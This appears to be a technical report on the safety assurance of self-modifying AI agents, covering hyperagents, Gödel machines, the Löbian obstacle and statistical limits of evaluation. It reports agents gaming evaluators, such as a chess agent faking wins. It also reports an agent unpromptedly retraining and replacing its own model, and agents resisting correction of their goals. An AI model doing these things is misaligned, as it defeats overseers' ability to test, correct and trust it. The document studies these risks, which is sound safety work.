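# Safety risks of AI agents that rewrite themselves: open design spaces and the limits of external evaluation

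## What self-modifying agents are and why they are hard to assure

A self-modifying agent is an AI agent that can change the code, prompts, memory or weights that determine its later behaviour. Usually it alters its own code, the altered version is scored on a set of tasks, and the scores influence which version it alters next. The idea goes back at least to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003 as a program that rewrites itself only once it has proved the rewrite beneficial. More recent systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) and the "hyperagents" developed from it (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *HYPERAGENTS*, 2026), test their changes rather than proving them beneficial.

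Self-modifying agents are a problem for safety assurance, which means a reasoned, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Most of that evidence comes from tests of a particular version. If the system can rewrite itself, the running program may soon differ from the tested one, and in some designs the system may also have changed the procedure that produces later versions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like.

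### What an agent can edit

An agent is built around a foundation model, a large pretrained model that takes in text and produces text. The model answers once each time it is called, so developers make an agent by running it in a loop. A program sends the model a task, carries out the actions it requests, such as running a command or opening a file, returns the results and repeats until some stopping condition is met. The prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model make up the scaffold, which *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls the harness. The scaffold consists largely of ordinary files, so an agent with a file editor can change its own scaffold, for instance by rewording a prompt or adding a tool that searches a codebase.

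Edits to memory are easier to overlook. An agent that writes "this customer wants the short report" in a notes file has changed its later behaviour without changing its code. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as self-evolving only if the change has a lasting effect, so following an instruction for only one conversation does not qualify.

In the hyperagent experiments, the foundation model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, instead let an open model with 27 billion weights edit them, giving it access to its graded answers to practice problems and a Python session with all training tools switched off. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. A 9-billion-weight model of the same family, with the same task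 and tools, submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to 0.0%. The work is a preprint, and The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication as of 26 November. Each session starts from the original weights, so gains do not accumulate across sessions. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes something closer to a continuing process, in which the edited model writes the next edit.

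*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers of production systems to rule out edits to weights altogether because they could in principle change an agent's objectives. It treats adding skills to a library as safer, but says the additions still need human review.

Finally, the optimiser is the part of the system that proposes and applies the changes. Researchers usually write it by hand and keep it fixed while the agent improves, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains for programs that improve prompts. In a hyperagent, the optimiser, which Zhang and colleagues call the meta agent, is part of the same editable program as the code that solves tasks.

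A company that uses AI to build its next model differs from an agent that modifies itself, although people call both "recursive self-improvement". In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in that phrase refers to. At such a company, an existing model writes code and runs experiments inside an organisation of people and computers to help produce a new model, and the old model need not change. Researchers who build self-modifying agents can publish the code and logs of a whole run, as Zhang and colleagues did, but outsiders studying company research depend on what the laboratories publish, as Chen and colleagues note. AI can write a high share of a company's code without any agent rewriting itself. Nor can researchers use a gain in a small self-editing experiment to measure how fast a company's research is moving.

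### The loop, on one small coding agent

The hyperagent experiments start from something about as simple as a coding agent with a frozen foundation model, a short prompt and two tools, one for shell commands and one for editing files.

An archive holds the agents produced so far. Suppose it holds three: the starting agent, which solves 20% of the test tasks, and two children of that agent, which solve 30% and 40%. A selection rule picks the next parent. The rule that Zhang and colleagues use favours high scorers but discounts agents that already have many children. It gives each agent the weight

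w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the agent's score, m is the mean of the top three scores and n is the number of its children that compiled. Here m is 0.30, and the chances of selection come to about 7% for the starting agent, 38% for the weaker child and 55% for the stronger one. The rule spreads its choices on purpose, because a mediocre agent may have good descendants.

Suppose the draw selects the 40% agent. Its optimiser receives the location of its own code, the results of earlier evaluations and the number of rounds left. The logs show that many of the agent's patches failed tests the agent had never run, so the optimiser adds a step that runs a project's available tests before the agent submits a patch. The child is a copy of the parent with that step added.

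An outer program now runs the child on a set of coding tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, Zhang and colleagues start with 10 tasks and add 50 more only if the agent solves over 40% of the first 10. A task counts as solved when the agent's code passes every test in a predefined suite. The tasks and the scoring code together form the evaluator.

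Systems differ most in what they do next. Zhang and colleagues keep every child that compiles, even if it does worse than its parent, though a poor score makes it less likely to become a parent itself. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) instead requires each proposed change to pass a gate on scores and cost. Neither kind of rule screens out a child for unsafe behaviour unless the evaluator or a separate check tests for that behaviour.

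| Step | What carries it out | Can a hyperagent edit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a parent | Selection rule | No, except in one preliminary experiment |
| Propose and apply an edit | Optimiser | Yes |
| Run the child on test tasks | The child's own code, inside a fixed sandbox | The child's code, yes; the tasks and time limits, no |
| Score the child | Evaluator | No |
| Keep or discard the child | Outer program | No |

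The evaluation boundary separates what the agent can edit from the evaluator, data and limits that it cannot. Hyperagents also cannot change the foundation model or the total number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues say that every real system has some fixed boundary of this kind, down to its hardware. Their design moves the boundary outward to let the agent edit one large additional component, the optimiser.

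### Why the optimiser matters more

Changing an agent's task-solving code alters how it solves tasks, while changing its optimiser also alters which agents it will propose from then on. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure these two effects separately. They took hyperagents that had evolved while reviewing research papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot, and transferred parts of them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They then held the optimiser fixed for 50 rounds and recorded how much more accurate the best resulting agent was than the starting agent.

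Over five runs, the median gain was zero with the original optimiser and the original task-solving code. Moving only the evolved task-solving code brought a gain of 0.100, while moving only the evolved optimiser brought 0.620, almost as much as the 0.630 from moving both. The interval around the 0.100 runs from 0.0 to 0.560, so the contrast is less clear than it looks from the medians. The starting agent also scores zero because its answers are in the wrong format, and some of the gain probably comes just from fixing that.

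The evolved hyperagents themselves scored 0.0 on mathematics grading before any further editing. An evaluator who tested only their answers would have found them no better than the starting agent, although their optimisers were far better at producing capable successors. Testing an agent's current behaviour may therefore reveal very little about what it will become after modifying itself.

The two kinds of edit cannot always be separated. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one coding agent both solves the tasks and edits itself, under instructions from a fixed, handwritten procedure. Rewriting its own code is a coding task, so an edit that makes the agent better at coding probably makes it a better optimiser too.

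### Sixty agents, or more than anyone can list

The design space is the set of all agents that the permitted edits can produce. Suppose an agent may choose among 5 prompts, 4 tool sets and 3 settings for how long it works before giving up. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible agents. If testing each one takes an hour, a single machine can test all 60 in two and a half days, so evaluators can test every version the agent could choose before it makes its first choice.

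Suppose the same agent can now edit its own Python program. Python is a general-purpose language, and Zhang and colleagues say that a hyperagent that can edit any of its code could in principle build any computable machine. Nobody can list all these programs in advance. Even for a file of 100 characters, using the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, there are roughly 10^198 possible texts. Most are not valid programs, and a real run has finite storage, but no test plan could cover more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

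A design space is bounded if its designers limit it in advance, either to a listed set, such as the 60 agents, or to a capacity that is small relative to the test data. An unbounded design space has neither limit. The capacity condition comes from learning theory. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes the concern behind it: if self-edits can keep expanding what an agent can represent, with no limit, a finite amount of corrective feedback may stop generalising.

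The figure of 60 holds only if the menu covers everything that persists. If each of those agents can also write to a notes file, the design space has as many members as there are possible notes. The set of permitted edits is also a separate matter from who controls the evaluator. Chen and colleagues use "bounded self-refinement" to mean improvement against a fixed external evaluator. The main hyperagent experiments are close to bounded in that sense because the evaluator stays fixed, but their design space is about as unbounded as software allows.

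### The ordinary assurance argument

The usual case for releasing software rests on four premises: somebody tested this version, the tests resemble real use, the tester is independent, and the version in use is the one that passed. Organisations can apply the same reasoning to agents as long as people control the changes. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes that an organisation must approve each change to a deployed agent before making it, and studies how far the organisation's existing logs can inform that decision.

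Self-modification first makes it harder to establish which version of an agent was tested. In conventional testing, a developer changes the software between rounds, so it is clear what each round tested. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an agentic system can attempt a task and adapt within a single evaluation run. Even where versions are distinct, an old result may not apply to the next version. A single edit destroyed the 9-billion-weight model's ability to solve the problems. The natural remedy is to test again after every edit. *RADE* (2026) recommends running each update on a lasting set of old tasks and a set of new ones, and counting how often consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a human. If the type of outcome changes for 12 requests in 1,000, somebody inspects those 12. The count misses an answer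 that changes in content but not in type. Retesting also has to keep pace with the editing, which is easy for the 60 agents but may be infeasible for an agent that rewrites its program every few minutes.

Evaluators judge whether tests resemble an agent's real use based on the abilities they know it has. They may have good tests for an agent that only edits files, but none for a child agent that has written itself a tool for sending email. Memory can similarly widen what an agent does. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases in which harmless information becomes unsafe once the agent stores it and reuses it elsewhere with more authority, and cites work in which experience from benign tasks made agents less safe. The self-modification loop also favours agents that score well on the evaluator's tasks, so any property those tasks don't measure can gradually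 be lost.

The tester is not independent if the agent can edit the tests. An evaluation boundary is meant to prevent such edits, but information can still cross it. Hyperagents read their earlier evaluation results before they propose an edit, and an agent can learn from such results what the scorer rewards without editing the scoring code. Zhang and colleagues keep a separate set of test tasks for the final evaluation, but they acknowledge that this does not eliminate gaming of the training score. Hiding the tests helps less if the same tests are used to judge many proposals, because each result reveals information about them. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that a hidden audit reused in this way needs its own validity argument.

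The last premise, that people are using the version that passed, can fail even for agents that nobody designed to modify themselves. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found that one deployed agent's performance changed when no release was recorded, so the release history could not show whether earlier results still held. A self-modifying agent in live use is meant to change between releases. In controlled experiments for Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent on a routine maintenance job also modified itself without being instructed to, retraining and replacing the model that its future instances would run on.

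A developer can recover much of the safety case by stopping self-modification before deployment. The developer chooses one agent from the archive, freezes its code, memory and weights, tests it on tasks that were not used to select it, and deploys exactly that agent. It is then ordinary software, and the main remaining doubt is whether the new tests cover abilities that no human designed. However, the agent no longer learns in use, which may have been the reason for building it. If it keeps editing itself after deployment, the safety case has to cover agents that do not exist yet, and tests of the current agent cannot provide that evidence unless the developer can list every possible successor.

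## Proofs about programs that rewrite themselves

Unlike a test, a proof can cover programs that do not exist yet. If an agent made only edits that it had proved to be improvements, nobody would need to list its possible successors. Theorems of this kind are about idealised agents, so they can settle what is possible in principle but apply to a working agent only as far as it meets their assumptions.

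### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer whose initial program has two parts. One part interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, however weak. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a rewrite of the program and a proof that the rewrite is worth making. The rewrite may change any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

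The searcher reasons from axioms that the designers write in advance. These axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the initial program is, which inputs count as reward, what resources actions use, and whatever the designers know about the environment. They also include the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. For example, a reward axiom might state that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input equals 11. A program can contain a description of itself without circularity, because a program can print its own text.

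A further axiom states the goal as a utility function. Schmidhuber's standard example is the reward that the machine can expect from the present step t until the end of its life at step T:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Time spent searching for proofs is time in which the machine could be earning reward, so this function already charges for the search. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs line by line, and the only instructions available to them add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or make some similarly safe change, so an invalid proof cannot arise. The search succeeds when the last line of a proof is the target theorem:

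u(switch to the new program at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

The machine then transfers control to the new program. The right-hand side is the value of continuing with the present program, which will keep searching and will switch later if it finds a proof for some other rewrite.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 per step. Rewrite A deletes the proof searcher, takes 100 steps to install, and then earns 1.5 per step. It is worth 900 × 1.5 = 1,350, more than the 1,000 from never changing. But suppose the searcher, if kept, would find rewrite B after 200 steps, and B takes 100 steps to install and then earns 2 per step. Waiting for B is worth 200 + 700 × 2 = 1,600. The target theorem for A is therefore false, and the machine will not switch to A unless its axioms are faulty.

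Schmidhuber calls such switches globally optimal for this reason. He proves that, if the axioms are consistent, switching has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. He notes in *2006* (2007), a short later summary, that this covers even rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. A proof that a switch is good also accounts for every later switch it makes possible, so the machine needs no separate theory of how to improve the way it improves itself.

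A rewrite is optimal only compared with what this particular searcher would otherwise go on to do, so a better program may exist that the searcher would never find. The optimality also depends on the axioms being true, not just consistent. If the designers wrote that a sensor is accurate and it is not, the machine can give a valid proof for a harmful rewrite. The utility function matters just as much. If it rewards speed and leaves out safety, the machine may be able to prove correctly that deleting a safety check increases utility.

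Nobody can run such a machine on a realistic agent, partly because the proof search takes too long. Schmidhuber's searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time that shrinks with the program's length. With 50 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions starts with a share of 1 in 50²⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁴. Even if that program could write its proof in a microsecond, the search could take about twenty billion times the age of the universe and still be within its guaranteed time limit. Computer scientists still call the searcher's order of complexity optimal, because this slowdown factor does not grow with the difficulty of the theorem. Schmidhuber replies that the machine may prove early on that switching to a faster searcher is worthwhile, but it has to find that first proof with the slow one.

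The axioms are a harder problem. For the small coding agent described earlier, they would have to define a good patch and describe how future projects and users will behave. The agent's foundation model is arithmetic on a fixed set of numbers, so in one sense it is completely known. But proving that a reworded prompt will solve more tasks would require following that arithmetic through inputs that nobody has specified. Schmidhuber's own example of an easy proof shows how simple the world has to be. In it, pressing a lever brings reward, a long set-up phase brings none, and the machine proves that it should stop setting up and press the lever.

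Some improvements have no proof at all, because any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry anyone, since humans can't do much either when a rewrite's usefulness has no proof. That seems too hasty. Developers accept changes every day because they did well in tests, without being able to prove them useful, and the Darwin Gödel Machine does the same.

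### Rice's theorem and the cautious checker

A more modest plan is to let the agent propose any edit and have a separate checker approve only those that preserve some safety property, such as never emailing a certain private file. The ideal checker would give a correct yes-or-no answer for every program.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will email a particular file. For any program P, one can write a program Q that runs P without access to email and then emails the file. Q sends the file if and only if P stops. Such a checker could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

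Henry Gordon Rice generalised the argument in 1953. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide a non-trivial behavioural property correctly for all programs. Suppose a program that runs forever without output lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Given any program P, and a program G that has the property, we can write a program Q that runs P and then does whatever G does. Q behaves like G, and so has the property, if P stops, but lacks it if P never stops. Deciding whether Q has the property would therefore mean deciding whether P stops, which no program can do for every P.

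This result is about a single checker for all programs. It does not cover facts about a program's text, such as whether the file is shorter than 1,000 lines or mentions a network library, and it does not cover a fixed list of programs. For the 60 agents in the earlier example, a correct table of 60 answers exists and a program could print it, although somebody still has to find the answers. A real computer also has finite memory, so in principle one could follow it through every state it can reach. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, roughly 10²⁴⁶⁶, so finiteness alone is little practical help. Schmidhuber makes the more encouraging point that a machine with a limited lifetime meets only a limited number of events, and that many questions about those events have manageable answers.

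The theorem allows a cautious but imperfect checker, which approves a program only if it finds a proof of safety within a set time and rejects everything else. If its proof rules are sound and it checks the right safety property, it will not approve an unsafe program.

The checker also rejects some safe programs. For example, a program might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and email the private file if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. The checker rejects it, perhaps wrongly. In all, it must reject infinitely many safe programs. If it rejected only finitely many, a programmer could add them as a list of exceptions and build the perfect checker, which cannot exist.

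Even if the checker refuses infinitely many programs, this may be only a small nuisance, because the agent can often get the behaviour it wants from a different program that is easier to check. For example, it could send all outgoing messages through one short function that blocks the private file. The checker then only has to confirm that the program has no other way to send anything, whatever the other 10,000 lines do. Run-time monitors use the same idea. The agent loses some speed, any legitimate messages that the function blocks by mistake, and the freedom to edit that function.

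The number of good edits a checker rejects depends mostly on what it has to prove. The coding agent's earlier edit added a test run before each patch. A checker might well prove that the new version still writes only to its own folder, but it is very unlikely to be able to prove that the patches will be better. The Gödel machine would require that second proof, so it would reject an edit that most developers would accept at once. Proof is therefore more promising for a few precisely defined limits than for improvement in general. Some properties people want in a safe agent, such as not misleading its user, have no definition that a checker could use.

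### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent works by proof and wants to build a successor that does too. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found that the obvious way to set this up fails. They call agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of agents very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Trust here means only that the parent can prove that whatever its successor does will serve the goal.

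The difficulty comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal system that contains arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement "T has a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is:

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ.

Although the formula in brackets means only "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", T can prove it only for statements φ that it proves anyway. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence ψ, constructed so that T proves it equivalent to (□ψ → φ). If T proves ψ, then it proves both (□ψ → φ) and □ψ, and therefore φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves (□ψ → □φ). By assumption, T also proves (□φ → φ), so it proves (□ψ → φ), which is equivalent to ψ. Since T now proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and from that it gets φ.

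When φ is 0 = 1, a system that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1" would also prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The trouble for the parent then arises as follows.

1. The parent takes an action only after proving in T that the action leads to its goal.
2. The successor follows the same rule and uses the same system T. It will meet situations that the parent has not seen, so the parent cannot work out its actions in advance.
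3. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that if the successor takes an action b, then T has a proof of "b leads to the goal".
4. To approve the successor, the parent has to get from "T has a proof that b leads to the goal" to "b leads to the goal", for every b the successor might take.
5. By Löb's theorem, T allows that step only for those actions about which it can already prove "b leads to the goal" outright.

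The parent can therefore approve the successor only if it could have verified each of the successor's possible actions itself, in which case it has little need for a successor. This problem comes from the limits of what the parent can prove, so it can arise even with a harmless successor, such as an exact copy of the parent on a faster computer.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem has a related gap. It assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but if they are, the machine cannot use them to prove their own consistency. If a rewrite is valuable only because the new proof searcher will make good rewrites later, the machine appears to need the step that Löb's theorem blocks.

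There are several ways around the obstacle, each with a drawback. One is to have a stronger system prove a weaker one reliable. A parent that uses a system T₁₀₀ can prove T₉₉ reliable and approve a successor that uses it, that successor can approve one that uses T₉₈, and so on. But each generation reasons with a weaker system than the last, and after 100 generations the agent can approve no more successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also present constructions that do not run out of levels. One leaves the number of remaining levels as an unspecified quantity κ and gives each successor κ − 1. The count never visibly reaches zero, but the agent still reasons as if its line of successors were finite. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regard the underlying puzzle as only partly solved.

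Another approach is to prove something weaker. Schmidhuber allows a relaxed target theorem, in which the new program need only be at least as good as the old one. If the parent can prove that a new program will do exactly what the parent would have done, with no loss of time, it can switch without proving that its own reasoning is reliable. This permits tidier code, but not a successor that acts differently. The parent can also stay in place and require a proof for each action the successor proposes. It can then draw the conclusion from the proof itself, without the step that Löb's theorem rules out. However, it must check every action and can never delegate the checking.

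The more radical response is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. The parent then no longer has a proof that the successor will serve the goal, only a judgement that building it is the better bet, which is only as good as the parent's probabilities.

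The obstacle has little bearing on present-day agents, because they do not choose their edits by proof. It matters to anyone who hopes to make them safe by adding a theorem prover. A prover could show that the next version respects a specific limit, but approving that version on the grounds that it will approve only good successors is a different and much harder task.

### Would a rational agent change its own goals?

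The obstacle concerns whether an agent can establish that an edit is good. A separate question is which edits an agent would choose if it knew exactly what each one would do. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent agent will protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions still pursue it.

Agents that maximise reward complicate this argument. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied idealised agents modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns by weighing up all computable environments. They let the agents alter their own inputs through a "delusion box", and let the environment read and rewrite the agents' code. They conclude that under reasonable circumstances the reward-maximising agent acts exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact, plausibly because once it can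 give itself full reward, only a change to its code can take that reward away. Of the four kinds of agent they compared, only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as intended.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when Omohundro's argument holds. At each step, the agent in the paper chooses an action in the world and a change to itself. It can replace its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, or its utility function, which gives every outcome a value between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies each future value by a discount factor γ once for every step of delay, then adds up the results. With γ = 0.9, a value of 1 at every step gives the maximum total, 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

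How an agent that can rewrite itself behaves depends on how it calculates the value of the future. A hedonistic agent judges each future outcome by whatever utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent judges by its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions even if it has just replaced that policy. A realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, but correctly predicts that the new policy will choose its actions.

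Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to set its own utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. Suppose the agent scores 0.5 per move when it plays properly. After the edit it has no reason to play well, and its careless moves score 0.1 by the original utility function.

| Agent | Value it gives to staying as it is | Value it gives to the edit | Choice |
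|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Refuses the edit |

The hedonistic agent counts 1 for every future move, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent wrongly expects to keep playing as before, so the edit doesn't change its sum, and the agent may well make the edit by accident. The realistic agent counts 0.5 for the current move and then 0.9 × 1 for the poor play that follows.

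Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of each result. Resetting utility to its maximum is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent is indifferent between edits, including ones that would wreck its performance. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it adopts later also acts optimally by its original utility function. This last result holds because, at each step, an optimal agent picks the best available pair of action and successor policy, and a successor that would act worse in any situation that might come up would lower the pair's value.

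That result holds only if the agent maximises exactly, knows what its edits do, and has a utility function and a model of the world that don't depend on whether it has edited itself. Even then, the theorem protects only the utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that the realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened. In this report's terms, that agent would be gaming its evaluator without changing its goal.

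A stable goal can still be unsafe. If the designers got the utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also modify itself to stop learning what people value, or to stop exploring, if learning and exploring lower its expected utility as judged by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge all these drawbacks. An evaluator's finding that an agent's goals stayed constant through many edits is therefore reassuring only if the goals were right to begin with.

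### What small mistakes do

No real agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, took the same model and asked what happens to an agent that is nearly, but not perfectly, optimal. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if its choice is worth at most ε less than the best one. When the guarantee holds at the start, they prove that the expected loss from step t onwards, compared with keeping the original policy, is at most

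min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The second term is the most the agent could earn. The first grows exponentially because a loss of size d at step t is discounted to γᵗ⁻¹ × d when valued from the start, so the agent can accept a very large later loss while staying within ε.

They also construct an agent that comes close to this bound. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns nothing. At each step the agent replaces its policy with the next one on a list. Policies up to some point in the list take action 1, and all later ones take action 0. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum discounted return of 10, the agent can take action 1 for 44 steps and then action 0 forever.

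| Step | Loss from that step onwards | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 35 | 3.49 | 3.60 |
| 45 | 10 | 10 |

An evaluator who watched the first 44 steps would see perfect behaviour. With the same 1% error, the bound reaches total loss sooner under heavier discounting, at step 8 if γ = 0.5 compared with step 460 if γ = 0.99. The bound is also an average over possible outcomes, so it permits rare disasters. If an edit permanently ruins the agent in a situation with a 1-in-100 chance, the expected loss here is at most 0.09, below the permitted 0.1.

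A program that never modifies itself could also work for 44 steps and then stop, and it would look just as good at the start. A guarantee that covers every situation the agent may reach, not only the first, rules this out for a fixed agent. Tětek and colleagues mean a fixed agent with this kind of guarantee when they say that the agent loses at most ε. With self-modification, a guarantee about the original policy covers the choice of the next policy, but not the decisions that later programs make. The exponential decline follows from this gap together with discounting.

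Setting ε to zero recovers the result of Everitt and colleagues, with a much shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues say that the result then holds "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, rather than in every case, as Everitt and colleagues stated. Both papers assume that the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability. No finite sequence of observations then has probability zero, so the correction seems to make no difference.

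Other imperfections are less harmful. If an agent maximises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong picture of the world, or too strong a preference for early rewards, its loss does not grow with time, because it and its successors keep acting optimally by its mistaken standard. The loss can still be substantial. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the utility function can cause a loss of up to 0.2 out of 10, while the loss from an error of 0.01 in the probabilities the agent gives to events is at most about 1.65. When any of these faults is combined with imperfect choice, the exponential term returns.

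The two papers therefore do not contradict each other. The safety result requires exact maximisation and fails if the agent can make even small errors indefinitely. All agents built on foundation models make errors, and these are far less regular than an error that always stays within a fixed limit ε, so the theorem does not cover such agents. Tětek and colleagues' result removes the guarantee of safety but is not evidence that these agents will decline exponentially. They study the worst case, let the agent make any edit at any time, and say that not every such agent need do so badly.

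They also assume that no human can correct the agent, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. If someone outside could establish every ten steps that the current version was again within 0.1 of the best, the expected loss would never exceed 0.1/0.9⁹, or about 0.26 out of 10, however long the agent ran. The theorem assumes each such guarantee. For a working agent, the guarantee would have to come from tests on a limited number of tasks, and the agent itself would have chosen which versions were available to test.

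## Statistical limits on testing a growing set of candidate agents

An agent's score on a sample of tasks is an estimate of its true success rate, which is how often it would succeed over all tasks of that kind. The score differs from the true rate by luck, which is about as likely to lower a single agent's score as to raise it. But selecting the highest scorer from many agents tends to favor one whose score was raised by luck.

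### The best of many scores

Suppose an archive holds 80 agents that succeed or fail independently of one another, each with a true success rate of 0.50, and each attempts 100 tasks. Each agent's score has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05. The largest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the best observed score will be near 0.50 + 2.43 × 0.05 = 0.62. The chance that at least one agent solves 60 or more tasks is about 90%. The top-scoring agent will still solve about half of the next 100 tasks.

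This overstatement grows slowly with the number of agents and shrinks with the number of tasks. The best of 4 such agents would score about 0.55 on average, and the best of 16 about 0.59. If all 80 agents attempted 1,000 tasks, the best score would be about 0.54.

Real agents differ in ability, so a high score also reflects some skill. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. When the test tasks are fresh, the best candidate's score overstates its ability on average by

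(1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in ability, and κ is the expected maximum, 2.43 for 80 candidates. If true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the noise, then h² is 0.5 and σ is 0.071. The best agent scores about 0.67, and its true rate is about 0.59. It really is better than average, but by about half as much as its score suggests. Related agents leave less room for luck, because a parent and child often fail the same tasks.

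Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each generation the model wrote four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of items. They measured real accuracy on another 600 items that the loop never used. In runs that followed a plan written in advance, the final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. On one task, sorting bank customers' queries, scores in the 16-item loops rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy did not improve. Hu and Tang tested only instructions, not code or agentic tasks. They expect the extra randomness of an agent's runs to increase the overstatement, to the extent that this randomness differs between candidates.

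A loop can produce much better agents even if its own scores are inflated and so a poor guide to how much better they are. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) tracks evolved agents on data-science coding problems that the loop did not use. In one run, their score rose from 0.691 for the starting agent to 0.823 by the sixth round and 0.863 for the final winner. Overfitting would have made the score peak and then fall.

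Scores can be a poor guide to which agent to keep. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a larger pool contained stronger candidates, but the gap between the best candidate and the one selected also widened. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four pools of agents, and in none did the highest scorer bring the largest mean improvement. All sixteen evolved agents it examined had gained some tasks and lost the ability to do others, so even an accurate average can hide the loss of something that matters for safety.

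### How many tasks are enough

If somebody lists N agents before testing begins, one formula limits the error of all their scores at once. For a single agent, Hoeffding's inequality says that the score on m independent tasks differs from the true rate by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). The probability that at least one of N scores is that far off is at most N times as large. Setting this equal to a chosen failure probability d and solving for ε gives

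ε = √((ln N + ln(2/d)) / (2m)).

With probability at least 1 − d, every agent's score, including the winner's, is within ε of its true rate, however the winner was chosen. For 80 agents, 100 tasks and d = 0.05, ε is about 0.20. A winner that scores 0.62 could therefore have a true rate from 0.42 to 0.82.

The number of test cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate agents, so even a long list of candidates can be tested with relatively few cases. Agents that can rewrite themselves in free text require many more, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length.

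| Set of possible agents | ln N | Tasks that suffice for an error of 0.10 (d = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0 | 185 |
| A menu of 60 | 4.1 | 390 |
| All texts of 100 keyboard characters | 455 | about 23,000 |
| All programs of 10,000 bits | 6,931 | about 347,000 |
| Programs of any length | no limit | no number |

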